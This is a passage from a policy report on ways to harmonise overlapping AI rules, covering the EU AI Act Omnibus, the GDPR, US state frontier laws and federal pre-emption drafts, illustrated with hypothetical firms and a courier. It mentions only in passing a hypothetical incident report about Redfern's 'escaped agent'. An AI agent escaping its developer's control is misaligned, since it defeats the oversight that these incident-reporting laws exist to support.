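| Single rule | One law displaces the rest | A US House of Representatives draft of June 2026 |

### One law yields to another

Article 86(3) of the AI Act uses this method for explanations. Article 2(13) will use it for products such as medical devices once the Commission has decided which requirements can be set aside.

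Manufacturers like setting aside overlapping requirements because this removes work that a shared form would only rearrange. But the remaining law can change later. If the EU loosened its medical device rules in 2030, an AI Act requirement that the Commission had set aside would not automatically return. The Omnibus partly addresses this by allowing a limitation only "where and to the extent that" the product law protects people equally well. A patient could argue in court that the limitation no longer met that condition, but only if she knew the requirement had existed.

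How much protection is at risk depends on the wording. On its most natural reading, Article 86(3) should not reduce the affected person's protection, whereas a whole group of duties stopped applying at once when machinery moved to Section B. Article 2(13) has not produced any results yet.

### Compliance with one law counts for another

An equivalence clause leaves both duties in force and lets a firm meet them together. The Omnibus added one to the AI Act for cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the European Union repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

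The method has a longer record in accounting. Until 2007, a foreign company listed in New York that used international accounting standards had to recalculate its profit and equity under American ones. In December 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, dropped this requirement for companies that follow the international standards as their issuing board publishes them, rather than a national variant. Critics feared that investors would lose useful information. A 2012 study by Kim, Li and Li found no evidence that the companies' shares became harder to trade or that their cost of equity rose.

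The SEC had advantages that AI regulators lack. The American and international accounting boards had been bringing their standards closer together since 2002, auditors checked the accounts, and most readers were professionals. AI developers have no comparable shared standard yet, and some of the people who need their information are not specialists, such as couriers.

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply the method to federal rules that Congress might write. According to Morrison Foerster, a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with requirements substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard instead. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with the state's requirements, and breaching it violates state law. The clauses in California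 and New York cover only incident reports, while the one in Illinois also covers the frontier framework and the yearly audit.

If a federal agency set incident-reporting rules as strict as the states', Redfern could send that agency one report about its escaped agent instead of reporting to three states, but it would still have to report to the AI Office in Brussels.

State legislators favour the clauses because their own officials decide what counts as equivalent, but that discretion is a drawback for developers. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025), California's Office of Emergency Services may recognise equivalent federal standards, so it may also decline to. A concern for the public is that California's clause doesn't require the federal rule to send reports to the state. As a safeguard, the office must withdraw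 its recognition if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions. Developers can't yet use the clauses for a general federal AI law, because Congress hasn't passed one.

### A shared form

From December 2027, the bank that scored the courier's loan application will have to assess the same new software twice, in a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

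The amended Article 27 lets the bank copy the relevant parts of its data protection assessment into its fundamental rights impact assessment, or refer to them. The AI Office must include this option in its questionnaire. The bank can therefore describe the software and the risk of wrongful refusals once, and add only the details specific to Article 27, such as how often it will use the software.

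The two assessments still go to different readers. The bank must send its Article 27 results to the authority that supervises its AI systems, but it normally consults the data protection authority only if a high risk remains. The loan applicant has no right to either document. A shared form saves writing without changing who learns what, so industry and regulators can both accept it, but it cannot close a gap in transparency.

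The Commission tested the method on a larger scale under the Digital Services Act. Platforms used to choose their own categories for moderation reports, which made the reports hard to compare. In November 2024 the Commission adopted templates with common categories and reporting periods. Platforms had to collect data in the new format from July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026.

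Platforms may interpret the same categories differently. Under the same law, they file their statements of reasons in a public database with standard fields. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. They found that platforms used the fields differently and that some entries did not match the platforms' own reports. The study does not cover the newer templates, but it suggests that a form needs clear definitions and someone to check the answers.

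The Omnibus also lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the technical file of a high-risk system, and notified bodies must accept it. This could bring start-ups real savings, but the Commission still has to decide how much detail the form will require.

### A lead authority

Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data across the EU deals mainly with a lead authority, the data protection authority in the country of its main establishment. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. Companies favour the system because they answer to one regulator instead of 27. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's authority leads on much of the industry.

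The privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. Ireland's data protection authority proposed to accept the legal basis that their owner, now called Meta, used for personalised advertising. Other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish draft. The Irish authority announced fines of €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

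That same May, noyb complained about Google to the French authority, which found that Google had no main establishment in the EU for the processing in question. Google therefore had no lead authority, and France fined it €50 million within eight months. Two cases with different legal questions can't prove that the system caused the delay, but the contrast fits the usual criticism that a lead authority that is slow, or sympathetic to the company, holds up everyone else.

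Defenders can answer that the Board did correct the Irish draft and that its decision applied across the EU. The EU has also changed the procedure. From April 2027, authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, and up to 12 more for the most complex ones.

Articles 75 to 75d of the AI Act, which the Omnibus rewrote or added, go further than the GDPR. They give the AI Office sole power over AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or a company in the same group, and over AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this power. National authorities keep some sensitive areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

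Redfern's general assistant runs on Redfern's own model, so the AI Office supervises it. The delivery platform's help chatbot runs on a model from Brenta, a separate company, so a national authority supervises the chatbot unless the platform is large enough to count as one of the EU's very large online platforms. If a warehouse uses Redfern's assistant to rank job applicants, its national authority still supervises the warehouse.

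The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises in the EU, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. A company that ignores its orders can face further payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it does not comply. Providers supervised by the AI Office report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must respond within four months. That deadline addresses one lesson of the GDPR, but it applies only to deciding whether to act, not to finishing the case. Article 75 does not let other authorities overrule a refusal the way the Board overruled Ireland under the GDPR. The arrangement therefore depends on the Office's staffing, and the Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office only within the limits of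 the EU budget.

A lead authority under one law also does little to reduce overlap between laws. The AI Office may use information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. If Redfern's assistant leaked couriers' data, the data protection authority would still need to carry out its own investigation.

### A common minimum

The Platform Work Directive sets only minimum standards, and the AI Act also lets member states pass laws that better protect workers when employers use AI. Trade unions favour this approach because they can win stronger protections in national law or collective agreements.

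Companies object that a minimum standard can produce 27 national versions of one duty. A company can avoid this problem by following the strictest version everywhere, but only if the versions differ in degree. Spain requires employers to inform works councils about algorithms, while Italy's broader law requires notices to individual workers. An employer covered by both laws has to give both notices, since neither includes the other.

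The directive also shows how long a minimum can remain on paper, since most member states missed its deadline.

A legislator must also decide how strict the harmonised duties should be. California's SB 53 is an obvious candidate for a federal minimum because New York and Illinois have copied much of it. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that federal law should let agencies set safety standards and hold companies to them. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act as it was then written, which required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York later rewrote the act to resemble SB 53.

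### A single rule displaces the rest

The AI Act already works partly this way, because member states may not add their own restrictions on AI unless the Act allows them. Brenta can therefore sell its model in Germany without studying a separate German AI act.

In the United States, the method is called pre-emption, meaning that federal law displaces state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a narrower proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could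 still regulate how people use the models.

New York City's hiring law would probably survive, because it regulates employers' use of software. Trahan's office said the bill would displace California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, along with part of the state's watermarking law. It said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

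Obernolte presented the draft as a step towards a clear federal framework that also protects people from new risks. Some of its duties are stricter than those they would replace. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, while Illinois requires one a year and only from 2028. The draft also allows penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day breach could cost Redfern $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

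Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the bill would turn the current floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed a useful test: a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The audits may meet this test, but displacing the summaries of training data would not unless Congress supplies its own version. Developers that sell models in the EU would still have to publish summaries there.

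The three-year limit weakens both sides' arguments. States could act again when the bar expires, so it would mostly delay them, but companies could face differing state laws again just after adjusting to the federal rule. In any case, Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

Senators then negotiated a different compromise, a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company could challenge a block in federal court. Nobody had published a text, and the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

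The White House has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, but in August the administration declined to publish the framework for them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules". A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release the framework. According to the unreviewed summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the administration also wants to displace state law and proposes no new regulatory bodies.

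Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that November's midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. If so, the states' equivalence clauses may matter more than pre-emption.

### Could the White House Accord count as equivalent?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees them all. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs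 sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

| State duty that a federal standard could replace | Closest part of the Accord | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports (all three states) | None | No |
| Frontier framework (Illinois) | Internal controls | No, because companies need not publish them |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Outside auditor or evaluator | No, but it comes closest |

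The Accord does not work for incident reports because none of its four layers requires a company to tell the government about an accident. It also lacks the Illinois audit's requirement that the developer publish a summary and a redacted report.

The Accord may also be the wrong kind of document for these clauses, which accept federal laws, regulations and guidance. It is a two-page agreement that creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". A state official would find it hard to call the Accord substantially equivalent to a statute with fines.

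Mascellino reports that the signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. If a federal agency later issued detailed standards as guidance, with public audit reports, Illinois could consider recognising them before its own audit duty starts in 2028. A developer that chose to rely on the federal standards would then break Illinois law if it failed to meet them, so a voluntary promise would become enforceable in that state.

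The review framework is unpublished, and if state officials and the public cannot read a federal standard, they cannot compare it with state standards.

### Who wants simpler rules, and why

Industry bodies argue most convincingly against duplicate reporting. When a bank describes the same software to two authorities, the loan applicant gains nothing from the second description, and the extra expense may burden a small lender more than a large one. The industry bodies' case is weaker when simplification means removing or delaying duties. The best-known effect of the Omnibus is a postponement, which saves firms money for a while without harmonising the laws.

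Digital rights groups reply that a duty that looks redundant to a firm can still be the only one a person can use. The courier in Berlin had only the GDPR to rely on, so removing the GDPR right as a duplicate would have left her with nothing. This argument supports keeping several routes open, but it doesn't justify defining "high risk" differently in each law.

Trade unions could lose out if specific laws were merged into general ones. The GDPR and the AI Act mostly treat a courier as an individual, so a merged law modelled on them could drop the collective rights in the Platform Work Directive. Unions, rather than individual couriers, brought the Bologna case against Deliveroo. Unions care mainly about what the rules contain, so one law covering every workplace could satisfy them if it kept the collective rights.

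State legislators can point to Congress's failure to pass its own law, and they argue that AI rules need frequent revision. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) recognises in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. A three-year bar could stop the state from passing it. The equivalence clauses strengthen the states' case by offering to accept a federal standard once an adequate one exists. But that case is weaker if each new state adds its own audit or report.

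The best case researchers can make is for harmonising the duties in stages. Graux and colleagues thought it too early for definitive evidence on the AI Act's effects, and the American cost study found inconsistency more harmful than repetition. These findings suggest aligning definitions and forms now, because a legislator can easily reverse those changes, and removing duties only after checking who has used the information disclosed under them. The drawback is that companies would keep paying for duplicate disclosures while the evidence was gathered.

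### Two methods applied to the courier's rights

Suppose the courier returns to delivery work in Bologna. In January 2029, fraud software that reached the market in 2028 flags her account, and an employee closes it by clicking "confirm" without looking at the records. She now has three overlapping rights. The platform rules entitle her to written reasons and a review. The GDPR entitles her to an explanation because the employee did not meaningfully check the decision. The AI Act entitles her to an explanation of the software's role if the other two leave it out.

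The EU could adopt an equivalence clause under which the platform's same-day letter counts as its answer under all three laws. Alternatively, it could write a single rule for every decision that software makes or supports, whether about work, credit or benefits. We assume this rule would be a compromise between industries, requiring reasons and a human review within two weeks of a request and giving unions no special rights. We also assume people could still get a copy of their data, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects access to it.

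| | Three laws, as now | One letter counts for all three | Single rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the closure | 15 January, without asking | 15 January, without asking | By 29 January, if she asks that day |
| How the software used her data | By 15 February, if she asks that day | Only what the letter contains | By 29 January, as part of the reasons |
| Copy of her data | By 15 February | By 15 February | By 15 February |
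| Detailed notice to her representatives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right to reasons if she moves to a warehouse | Only under the GDPR or the AI Act, with their limits | As now | Same as for couriers |
| Same protection in Berlin | Only if Germany implements the directive | As now | Yes, directly |

With the equivalence clause, she gets one letter instead of three and keeps the platform rules' speed and collective rights, but she loses the detail the GDPR would have given her. The letter might state that her phone was two kilometres from a customer but not that her account would have stayed open at one kilometre. The EU could prevent this by letting the letter count only for what it explains, as the AI Act's cybersecurity clause does with the manufacturer's declaration. The platform would then save little unless it wrote a fuller letter.

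Under the single rule, the courier could lose two weeks' income before she learned why. Her union would lose the notice that lets it compare one courier's reasons with another's. But when she next works in a warehouse, she could demand reasons for a cut in her shifts even if the software were too simple or too old to be covered by the AI Act. She could do the same in Berlin without waiting for the German parliament to legislate.

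A worker is better off under a narrow equivalence clause if she is a courier, and under the single rule if she works in a warehouse. The EU could give both workers the better option by making the single rule a minimum and keeping the platform rules on top of it. Delivery platforms would then still have to follow two laws, which they wanted to avoid.
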